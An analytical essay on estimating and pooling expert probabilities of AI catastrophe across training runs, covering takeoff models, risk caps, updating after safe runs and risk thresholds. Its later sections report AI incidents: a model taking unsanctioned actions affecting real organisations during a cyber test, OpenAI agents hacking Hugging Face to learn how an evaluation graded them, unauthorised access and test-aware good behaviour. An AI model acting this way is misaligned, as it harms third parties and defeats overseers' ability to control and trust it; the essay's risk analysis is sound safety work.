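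If the members have all made rough estimates of the same hazard, it makes more sense to pool the hazards first, which gives a cumulative probability of 10%. But five estimates this far apart leave the pooled odds uncertain by about a factor of five, and that uncertainty persists through all ten scale-ups. Averaging the cumulative probability over it, with the same bell curve that turned 1% into 3% for a single event, gives about 19%. The log-odds and rival-theories accounts therefore differ less than twofold over ten scale-ups, compared with twelvefold for a single event before we adjust for this uncertainty.

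One expert's own uncertainty has the same effect. The expert who was 90% sure that a run's hazard was between 0.01% and 10% has a mean of 2.1% when a bell curve in log odds represents that belief. Compounding the mean over ten runs gives 19.5%, but the correct figure is 12.5% if the expert is unsure about a single hazard that applies to every run. Compounding the median of 0.33% would give only 3.3%.

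### Hazards that rise with capability

Successive models may become more dangerous as their abilities grow. Suppose the first scale-up has a hazard of 0.1% and the hazard doubles each time, reaching 51.2% at the tenth:

| Scale-up | Hazard | Cumulative probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 6 | 3.2% | 6.2% |
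| 7 | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 12.8% | 23.4% |
| 9 | 25.6% | 43.0% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 72.2% |

The last two scale-ups account for 1.01 of the cumulative hazard H of 1.28. Stopping after the eighth would lower the probability of catastrophe from 72% to 23%, while making the first five completely safe would lower it only to 71%.

If a forecaster knew the first five hazards exactly and assumed that the next five would have the same average, they would predict a total of 6%.

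The total is sensitive to the first hazard. If the first hazard were 0.05% and doubled in the same way, the total would be 43%. Doubling from 0.1% also can't continue past the tenth scale-up, because the eleventh would have a hazard of 102.4%. For longer series, an analyst can instead double the amount that each scale-up adds to H, because H has no upper limit.

### Dependence between runs

Compounding a constant hazard can greatly overstate the danger if the same cause determines the outcome of every run. Suppose a developer turns on an AI system with a 5% chance of destroying the world in its first month. Compounding 5% a month over five years gives 95%. But if the system's goals were already either safe or unsafe when training ended, and an unsafe system would act at once, the probability is still 5% after five years, and running more copies doesn't raise it.

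The same could be true of a series of ten scale-ups. If they all use one method of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend), and the method either works every time or fails the first time, a 5% chance of failure stays at 5% over the whole series. Applying 5% to each run, as if the runs were independent, would wrongly give 40%. The product formula still holds, because the hazard is 5% in the first run and zero in each later run, given that the first was safe.

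This is an extreme case of persistent uncertainty, in which the unknown hazard is either 0% or 100%. For a given mean hazard m, the cumulative probability over n scale-ups can be anywhere from m, in this extreme case, to 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, if the hazard is known exactly. With the panel's mean of 12.2% and ten scale-ups, the range is 12.2% to 73%. A regulator who knows only the mean therefore can't determine whether ten scale-ups are six times as dangerous as one or no more dangerous at all.

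Many failures in engineering fall between these extremes. New hardware and software mostly fail when someone first turns them on, and the hazard then declines. If a system's hazard is 5% in the first month and halves every month after that, the cumulative probability of failure levels off at 9.7%.

Other dangers do compound. A well-behaved model may still respond disastrously to a few unusual requests that nobody has identified, so each request is a new chance of failure even though the model stays the same. If one request in a million has this effect and requests arrive at random, the chance of at least one disaster in a million requests is 63%.

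Dependence between runs can also raise the total risk above the figure for independent runs. Suppose a dangerous ability is certain to emerge in exactly one of ten scale-ups, each equally likely, and leads to catastrophe half the time. Before the series starts, each scale-up has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe. At most one of them can, so the chances add up to 50%, whereas ten independent 5% chances would compound to about 40%.

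An analyst who asks only for a hazard per run can't distinguish between these cases. Also asking each expert for the probability over the whole series would help. If an expert gives 5% for the next run and 6% for all ten, compounding the 5% would badly misrepresent their view.

### Danger per advance and danger per month

So far, the danger has come mostly from the number of scale-ups, but some of it may depend on time instead. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with distinguishing state hazard from step hazard. State hazard accumulates as long as the world stays in a given condition, so an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step hazard comes from moving to a new condition and generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes.

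For AI, step hazard is the danger of each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody knows yet. State hazard is the danger from each month that models of a given capability exist, because they have more opportunities to do harm the longer they operate. An expert's figure therefore needs to be per advance for step hazard and per period of time for state hazard. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* accordingly estimates the risk from events such as an invention separately from the risk over ten or fifty years.

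Slowing down affects the two hazards differently. Suppose each of ten scale-ups has a step hazard of 1%, and state hazard adds 0.1% a month:

| | A scale-up every 6 months | A scale-up every 12 months | Every 12 months, with both hazards halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From step hazard alone | 9.6% | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| From state hazard alone | 5.8% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Both together | 14.8% | 19.8% | 10.4% |

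If the extra five years bring no safety progress, halving the pace raises the cumulative probability from 14.8% to 19.8%, and the whole increase comes from state hazard. The slower schedule is safer if the extra time lowers both hazards by more than about 27%. Most of the disagreement over slowing down is about the size of this reduction, which depends on how useful the added safety research would be.

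Stopping training runs altogether removes step hazard while the stop lasts, but state hazard continues. At a state hazard of 0.1% a month, the cumulative probability of catastrophe would reach 50% after about 58 years.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) explain when step hazard does depend on speed. They model the hazard rate as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). A faster society spends less time at each level of technology, so the cumulative hazard over a given advance is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the cumulative hazard. If simultaneous experiments are more dangerous than the same experiments done one after another, ζ might be 2, and halving the speed would then halve the cumulative step hazard. If ζ is 0, the hazard is pure state hazard, and halving the speed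 doubles the cumulative hazard.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually positive and may be high. Growth can bring protective technology sooner, and it can make society richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. But the conclusion depends on how policy responds. In one of their examples, safeguards improve over time regardless of the state of technology. Faster progress then raises cumulative hazard from a finite amount to infinity, which makes eventual catastrophe certain.

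Bostrom considered the state hazards of a world without advanced AI low compared with the step hazard of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, this was a large part of his case against faster progress in computer hardware. The comparison changes once dangerous models are in use, because waiting is then hazardous too.

### Gan's models of a fast takeoff

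In 2026, the economist Li Gan built a model that includes both kinds of hazard. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the probability that people irreversibly lose control over AI is 75%, so H is 1.39.

State and step hazard contribute equally at full speed. The monthly hazard rate rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 over the period, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, when AI is speeding up its own development. The chance of catastrophe is therefore about 29% in the first 15 months and, if the world survives those, 65% in the last three. Spreading the overall 75% chance evenly would give about 7% for every month, some 16 times too high for the first month and far too low for the last.

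Many of these features are inputs to the model, not findings:

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the period at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Probability if the government caps risk | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Share of state hazard | Half | Gan's assumption |
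| Share of hazard in the second half of the capability range | Three quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Effect of a month of safety research at the usual level | Removes 8.3% of all later hazard | Fitted to give the 40% |

The first three values come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group offered the numbers as an illustration and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan likewise calls the magnitudes "judgments, not estimates". In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan treats 75% as the top of a range and repeats the main calculations with 25%. With the same timing, a total of 25% would mean about a 7% chance in the first 15 months and then 19% in the last three.

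An analyst who is unsure which total probability is right should average the probabilities rather than the hazards, because the uncertainty persists through the whole period. If totals of 75% and 25% are equally likely to be right, the overall probability is 50%. Averaging the two cumulative hazards and converting the result back to a probability would give 57%.

The model is more useful for showing how pace and safety research interact. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) explains that slower research spreads the same capability gains over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. But safety knowledge lowers both hazards for every later model. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research at the usual level cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been.

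In the racing model, three competing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common limit on their research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, extends the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1%. This result can't count as independent evidence for slowing down, because Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability from 75% to 40%.

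Gan also considers what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that cuts the share of computing power devoted to capability research from 50% to 7.7% extends the period from 18 to 30 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers it by 4.7 points. Early models carry little state hazard, so waiting with them adds little risk. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies then pass through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes step hazard is proportional to speed. If step hazard rose more than proportionally, the faster progress after a pause could make the pause harmful.

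### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project suggested that the US government could cap the existential risk each company may incur, for example at 1% a month. Independent assessors with access to a company's systems would estimate the risk in advance.

A hazard of 1% a month compounds over 18 months to 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or 16.5%, for one company. Three companies with independent hazards accumulate 54 company-months, which gives 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%.

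This is close to the group's starting figure of 40%. The group judged that good regulation could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, 40% is 0.94% a month for each company, which the group rounded to 1%. This is an average, and AI Futures Project noted that the maximum for any one month would be higher, since early months would probably carry less risk than later ones.

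However, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, and a cap that works by slowing companies down would make it longer. At 1% a month over 30 months, the cumulative probability is 26% for one company and 60% for three. To keep the total for three companies to 40% over 30 months, each company's average would have to fall to 0.57% a month.

The group itself called the threshold enormously high and compared it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the event would be much worse than an aircraft failure.

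The 42% also depends on the companies' hazards being independent. If all three relied on the same flawed safety method, and it failed for all of them in the same month or for none, the cumulative probability over 18 months would be 16.5%, the same as for one company. Assessors could also share an error. Suppose they report 1% for every company every month, but the true figure is equally likely to be 0% throughout or 2% throughout. The average is still 1%, but the cumulative probability for three companies falls to 33%.

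A monthly cap on the hazard limits the total probability of catastrophe only if the number of months is also limited. Gan studies a slightly looser cap of about 1.6% a month per company, and a rule that development may finish no more than a year late. If every company's hazard stayed at the cap for all 30 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 77%, a little higher than with no regulation. In the simulations, the probability is much lower because the hazard stays well below the cap most of the time. It is 8% or less under the policy that puts all spare computing power into safety research.

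Gan notes that a limit on cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly. For example, to keep the total probability at 10% for three companies, a regulator could allow them a combined H of 0.105, over any number of months. If they spread it evenly over 18 months, each company could incur about 0.2% a month, a fifth of the suggested cap.

Any limit of this kind requires someone to measure the hazard, and the panel shows how far apart such measurements could be. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a newer proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project, would instead regulate computing power, which auditors can check. They estimate that capping the share devoted to capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by about a year. A regulator could enforce that cap without agreeing on any probability, but would still need one to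 judge whether a year is enough, and Larsen and Dean think it most likely isn't.

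## Updating the hazard after runs without catastrophe

If developers complete several scale-ups without a catastrophe, an analyst who started by weighting the panel's five answers equally should shift weight from the high answers to the low ones. Ten safe scale-ups are almost certain if the hazard is 0.01% per scale-up and very unlikely if it is 50%. This update assumes that the hazard stays the same from one model to the next.

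### Reweighting the panel

Suppose each member is equally likely to be right at the start, and the right hazard applies to every scale-up. By Bayes' rule, each member's weight after n safe runs is proportional to wᵢ(1 − hᵢ)ⁿ, the old weight times the chance of the safe runs if that member is right. After ten safe runs, the weights are:

| Hazard per scale-up | Weight before | Chance of ten safe runs | Weight after | Contribution to the next hazard |
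|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 99.9% | 30.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 99.0% | 30.5% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 20% | 90.4% | 27.9% | 0.28% |
| 10% | 20% | 34.9% | 10.8% | 1.08% |
| 50% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

The expected hazard of the next run falls from 12.2% to 1.4% after ten safe runs. Most of the fall comes early, with the hazard at 8.0% after one safe run and 2.4% after five. The member who said 50% has almost no weight left, and the member who said 10% now accounts for about three quarters of the expected hazard. The two lowest members still have nearly equal weights, because ten safe runs are about equally likely at 0.01% and at 0.1%.

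Under these assumptions, the eleventh run is as dangerous as the first, and the estimated hazard falls only because the analyst has learned from ten runs without catastrophe. A developer also can't use the expected fall as a reason to start, because the panel's probability of completing all ten runs without catastrophe was only 65%.

Safe runs lower the expected hazard only if the analyst is uncertain about a hazard that persists from run to run. If each run has a new hazard drawn from the panel's five figures, the expected hazard stays at 12.2% however many runs are safe. The estimate also stays fixed if the analyst pools the answers into a single hazard, such as the log-odds pool's 1.0%, and treats it as known. To learn from safe runs, the analyst has to keep the whole distribution. For example, the expert who was 90% sure that the hazard lay between 0.01% and 10% would lower the mean from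 2.1% to about 0.9% after ten safe runs.

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics to argue that the discount rate should fall over time when the right rate is uncertain. A discount rate determines how much less a future benefit is worth than the same benefit today. Suppose the right rate is constant but equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%, so its average value is 18 cents. A steady rate of 1.7% would give the same value, even though the two rates average 4%. By the hundredth year, the effective rate for one more year is close to 1%, because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average value.

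The chance of surviving n runs corresponds to the discount factor. As safe runs accumulate, the panel's expected hazard falls towards, but never below, 0.01%, the lowest estimate any member gave. It is 0.21% after 100 safe runs and 0.04% after 1,000.

### What safe runs can rule out

An analyst who distrusts the starting weights can instead ask which hazards would make the safe runs surprising. The 95% upper bound is the hazard at which n safe runs in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

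h = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n. Ten safe runs leave an upper bound of about 26%, which rules out only one member of the panel:

| Hazard to rule out | Safe runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

At two scale-ups a year, ruling out 1% would take about 150 years. The regulator whose limit is 0.5% would need 598 safe runs.

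Analysts who always use this method will set the bound below the true hazard at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that the hazard has a 95% probability of being below 26%, because that probability depends on the starting distribution.

Tests of a finished model provide far more trials than training runs do, but a model in use has far more chances to fail. A billion safe answers leave an upper bound of three catastrophic answers in a billion, so a model that answers a billion requests a day could still produce three a day. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that even billions of samples may contain no example of a very rare behaviour, and proposes estimating its probability from the model's internal structure instead. For example, if a catastrophic action required 20 internal features to be active together, and each was independently active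 for one input in 100, the probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. In the centre's experiments, however, such methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which draws rare cases more often and corrects for doing so.

### Laplace's rule and the starting distribution

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no catastrophes in ten runs, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%, about six times the panel's 1.4%.

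Laplace's rule follows from assuming, before the first run, that every hazard between 0% and 100% is equally plausible. That assumption gives hazards below 1% only a 1% chance, although two of the five panel members gave such hazards and a third said exactly 1%. An analyst could instead treat every order of magnitude as equally plausible, but would then have to choose a lowest possible hazard:

| Starting distribution | Expected hazard at the start | After 10 safe runs | After 100 safe runs |
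|---|---|---|---|
| Flat over percentage points (Laplace) | 50% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Panel of five, equal weights | 12.2% | 1.4% | 0.21% |
| Flat over orders of magnitude, from one in a million to 100% | 7.2% | 0.84% | 0.11% |
| Flat over orders of magnitude, from one in ten billion to 100% | 4.3% | 0.45% | 0.06% |

After ten safe runs, the highest figure is about 18 times the lowest, and the ratio is almost the same after 100. Lowering the smallest possible hazard from one in a million to one in ten billion nearly halves the result, and analysts could not feasibly observe enough runs to tell which limit is right. Laplace's rule gives the most pessimistic row of the table, though an analyst might choose it because it seems neutral.

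### When the next model is more dangerous

All these calculations assume that the hazard is the same for every run, but it may rise with capability. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles with each run, the chance of five safe runs is still 97%, so observing them is very little evidence against such a rise.

Suppose an analyst thinks this path and no risk at all are equally likely. The expected hazard then rises as the safe runs accumulate, while the panel's falls:

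| Safe scale-ups so far | Next hazard, panel of constant hazards | Next hazard, doubling path or no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 1.7% | 11.1% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 18.6% |

After nine safe runs, the analyst has lowered the probability of the doubling path from 50% to 36%, but the tenth run on that path has a hazard of 51.2%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as a reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in newer ones. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

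Whether past safety carries over to later training runs depends on what produced it. A model may have caused no catastrophe because it lacked the ability or tendency to cause one, or because safeguards would have stopped it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined this question for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training, and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

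Evidence from safe runs may not transfer to later models. Suppose each model so far has had a 0.1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows whether a capable model would cause one with probability 1% or 90%. The chance of ten safe runs is 99.99% in the first case and 99.1% in the second, so observing them barely changes the odds between the two. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable, its hazard is 0.5% in the first case and 45% in the second. If the two cases were equally likely at the start, the expected hazard per run rises from about 0.05% to about 23%.

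METR's other reviews suggest that this kind of reassurance can weaken quickly. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found the company's evidence inadequate and relied on signs that the model couldn't do such work, including the lack of public reports that it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

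Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its February and August reports, although no catastrophe happened in between. If the hazard were constant, those months without a catastrophe could only have lowered the estimate.

One remedy is to state in advance which future models an assessment covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusions about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope. An analyst could similarly count only the safe runs whose models resemble the next one in ability, safeguards and training method. That would leave few runs, so the upper bound on the hazard would be high.

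### When nobody would be left to observe

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, people can only ever look back on safe runs. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes survival a misleading guide to some dangers. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe struck in some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. For people who exist today, the probability that it struck is

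PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this is 9.1%. Someone who estimated the danger from how often survivors find such a catastrophe in their past would therefore put it 5.5 times too low. As Q approaches zero, so does that frequency, and the error grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

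They write mainly about natural hazards, but one of their examples is the safety of particle colliders. Hut and Rees had argued that colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived more energetic natural collisions for about 4.5 billion years. But if such a collision could destroy the planet, we could be here to consider the argument only if the Earth had survived. Applied strictly to training runs, this reasoning would rule out updating on survival, so the panel's expected hazard would stay at 12.2% after ten safe runs instead of falling to 1.4%.

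A common reply uses the philosopher John Leslie's story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being killed, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. Similarly, someone who survives ten runs has reason to favour the low hazards, which made survival more likely.

The general model of Ćirković and colleagues also supports updating. It has N possible disasters, each with probability α, and starts with every value of α equally plausible. For observers who find no disasters in their past, the plausibility of each α is proportional to (1 − α)ᴺ, the same factor that reweights the panel. They warn against treating the frequency of past disasters as the hazard, which would give a hazard of zero after ten safe runs.

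Defenders of the stronger view can answer that survivors will always observe a safe history, whatever the hazard was. This argument is more persuasive for the Earth's history than for training runs, because nobody made a forecast 4.5 billion years ago. The panel's members existed before the first run and could assign a probability to surviving the series, so the case for an ordinary Bayesian update seems stronger for training runs.

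The dispute matters less for catastrophes short of extinction. An event that killed a tenth of humanity would leave nine tenths alive to record it, so its absence counts almost fully as evidence of a lower hazard.

Analysts can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on their own survival. Ćirković and colleagues describe how Tegmark and Bostrom used the ages of planets to estimate the rate of one type of cosmic disaster that would sterilise planets. If such disasters were frequent, observers would probably live on a planet that formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, so Tegmark and Bostrom inferred that these disasters happen less than once in a billion years. There is no comparable sample of other civilisations that have trained AI, but people on Earth can survive smaller failures and report them.

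### Near misses and incidents

Near misses are common enough to be counted. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 test runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The rate was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 36%. If all 43 runs had been clean, they would have shown only that the rate was probably below 7%.

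The rate applies only to those test conditions. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

An analyst also needs the probability that an incident escalates into a catastrophe, which a count of near misses doesn't provide. Suppose each of ten scale-ups brings 20 incidents and none of the 200 escalates. The 95% upper bound on the probability of escalation is then 1.5% per incident. With 20 incidents per scale-up, the hazard could be as high as 26% per scale-up, the same bound the analyst would get from ten scale-ups without a catastrophe and no incident count. Lowering that bound requires separate evidence about escalation, such as what stopped each incident and whether the same barrier would stop a more capable model.

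Incidents short of catastrophe can still change the weights on the experts' estimates. Suppose one kind of incident is four times as likely if the hazard is 10% or 50% as it is if the hazard is 1% or less. Seeing one such incident after ten safe runs raises the expected hazard from 1.4% to 3.5%, roughly its value after three safe runs.

People disagree about that factor of four. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. AI safety researchers mostly saw the incident as a crisis for alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan present their view as a middle ground between the safety and cybersecurity communities.

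Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation of test systems can fix the security failure, so that failure gives little reason to raise the hazard of the next model. The willingness to do harm, however, may well persist in that model.

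The severity of incidents matters as well as their number. In a June progress report, METR (2026) graded incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and by how deceptive it was. A rise on both scales would be more worrying than an increase in clumsy errors, because a model would probably have to knowingly exceed its instructions and deceive people to take control from them.

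Finding no incidents is weak evidence of safety if the search could easily have missed them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which staff found only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Even a complete search can't show how a model would otherwise act if it behaves well only because it detects signs of a test. In March, METR (2026) warned that such awareness may have weakened the results of an earlier Anthropic alignment assessment.

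Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. Luck also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. If two equally dangerous companies each had an independent 50% chance of a severe incident in a given year, there would be a 50% chance that only one of them had an incident.

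## Choosing and reporting a number for a decision

An analyst can combine the panel's five answers into a hazard for a single training run of 1.0%, 12.2% or several figures in between. The analyst can narrow the choice by listing the options under consideration, working out what each would be worth if each expert were right, and only then combining the results. The best summary of the five answers differs according to whether the payoff depends on the probability of catastrophe in one run, the probability over ten runs, or how long the world goes without a catastrophe.

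### Matching the summary to the payoff

In an online debate about averaging log odds, one participant imagined a choice between a sure value of 10 and a gamble that yields 500 with probability p and nothing otherwise. One expert puts p at 10% and another at 0.1%.

| | Pooled p | Expected value of the gamble | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.05% | 25.25 | The gamble |
| Log-odds pool | 1.04% | 5.2 | The sure 10 |

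The participant thought the gamble was the better choice. If the lower expert had said one in a billion, someone using the log-odds pool would reject the gamble even with a prize of 500,000, because the prize's expected value would be about 5. But if there is an even chance that the other expert is right, the expected value is about 25,000.

Expected value is linear in probability, so doubling p doubles the value of the gamble. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the gamble is worth either 50 or 0.5, and the average is 25.25, the same value the linear pool gives.

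A defender of the log-odds pool replied that this assumes the experts start from incompatible theories, only one of which is right. They also argued that the best pooled probability is the probability of the event given everything the experts said, regardless of how it will be used. On this view, a rule that forecasts more accurately should also lead to better decisions, and the log-odds pool has done slightly better in most accuracy tests.

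The defender is right that linearity doesn't settle how to pool, since it shows that a decision-maker needs the probability of the event but not that this probability is the average of the experts' answers. But it does mean that if the panel's members made random errors about the same risk, the regulator should use the 3% that allows for uncertainty in the log-odds pool, not 1.0%.

The participant's other example is an institution whose value is proportional to how long it lasts. One expert gives it a 10% chance of failing each year, which implies an expected lifespan of 10 years, and another gives it 0.1%, which implies 1,000 years. If the experts are equally likely to be right, the expected lifespan is 505 years. Averaging their probabilities before converting to a lifespan gives 20 years, and averaging their log odds gives 96.

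In general, suppose the payoff is a function f of the probability, and each of n experts is equally likely to be right. The single probability that gives the correct expected payoff is

p* = f⁻¹((f(p₁) + f(p₂) + … + f(pₙ))/n)

where f⁻¹ converts a payoff back into a probability. For the gamble, p* is the arithmetic mean. For the institution, it is 0.198% a year, the harmonic mean. For the panel, p* is 12.2% if the payoff depends on one run, but 4.2% per run if it depends on getting through ten with the same unknown hazard.

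The choice of pool can greatly change how much spending is justified. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the panel's log-odds pool implies about the same sum, and its linear pool implies $1.2 million. Few people could pay $1.2 million, so scaling the value in proportion to the risk breaks down for risks this large, but either figure would justify far more spending than the $1,000 implied by the panel's lowest answer.

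### Approving one run or ten

Suppose a safe training run benefits society by 1 unit and a catastrophe harms it by 19. A run with probability p of catastrophe then has an expected value of (1 − p) − 19p, or 1 − 20p, which is positive only if p is below 5%. A regulator with a 5% limit therefore treats a catastrophe as 19 times as bad as a safe run is good. A limit of 0.5% implies a ratio of 199. Someone who thinks human extinction is millions of times worse than losing the benefits of one model should set a far lower limit.

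The regulator should refuse the run at 12.2%, where the expected payoff is −1.44, and approve it at 3%, where the expected payoff is +0.4. The decision therefore depends on why the experts disagree. A regulator who thinks the rival-theories explanation has more than about a one in five chance of being right should refuse.

If the regulator must approve ten runs together or none, the payoff depends on the probability of catastrophe over the series and on how many safe runs come before it. With the panel's hazards equally likely, the results are:

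| Assumption about the hazard | Probability of catastrophe | Expected safe runs | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same unknown hazard in all ten runs | 35% | 7.3 | +0.6 |
| A new draw for each run | 73% | 5.2 | −8.6 |

If the hazard is the same for every run, approving all ten is slightly better than approving none, even though the first run on its own has a negative payoff. A safe first run makes the low hazards more plausible, so the later runs look better than the first. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 21 units instead of 19, approving all ten would be worse than approving none. If the hazard may rise with capability, the regulator also has good reason not to commit to ten runs in advance.

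### Paying for an evaluation first

The regulator could also pay for an evaluation before deciding on a single run. The value of information is the increase in expected payoff from learning something before choosing.

Suppose a perfect evaluation would reveal which panel member is right. Without it, the regulator refuses the run and gets 0. If the evaluation shows that the hazard is 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, the regulator approves the run, for payoffs of 0.998, 0.98 and 0.8 respectively. If the hazard is 10% or 50%, the regulator refuses the run and still gets 0. The average payoff over the five cases is 0.56, so the evaluation is worth up to 56% of the value of a safe run.

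The evaluation is worth this much because the experts disagree so widely that the regulator's decision depends on which of them is right. If all five answers lay between 10% and 15% with the same average, the experts would still disagree, but the regulator would refuse the run whichever of them was right, so the evaluation would be worth nothing.

An analyst who reduces the panel's answers to 1.0% and treats that figure as known would calculate that an evaluation has zero value. The regulator would then approve the run without one, although two of the five experts think the run is too dangerous. So the analyst should keep the experts' answers separate until after deciding whether to evaluate the run.

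Real evaluations are sometimes wrong. Suppose an evaluation raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where the hazard is 1% or less, and misses the danger in 10% of cases where the hazard is 10% or 50%. A pass would lower the expected hazard from 12.2% to 2.4%, and the evaluation would be worth 0.30. If it missed 30% of the dangerous cases, a pass would lower the expected hazard only to 5.8%. The regulator would still refuse, so the evaluation would be worthless. With the same false alarm rate, the evaluation has value only if it misses fewer than 25% of the dangerous cases.

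Before paying for an evaluation, regulators therefore need to know how often it misses real danger. METR raised this concern about Anthropic's methods, doubting that they would detect a higher risk.

### Risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards when a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk, but a capability threshold doesn't specify how much risk the company accepts.

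Other industries widely use risk thresholds. In the UK nuclear industry, a plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and regulators consider a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. In many industries, companies must keep reducing risks that fall between two such limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

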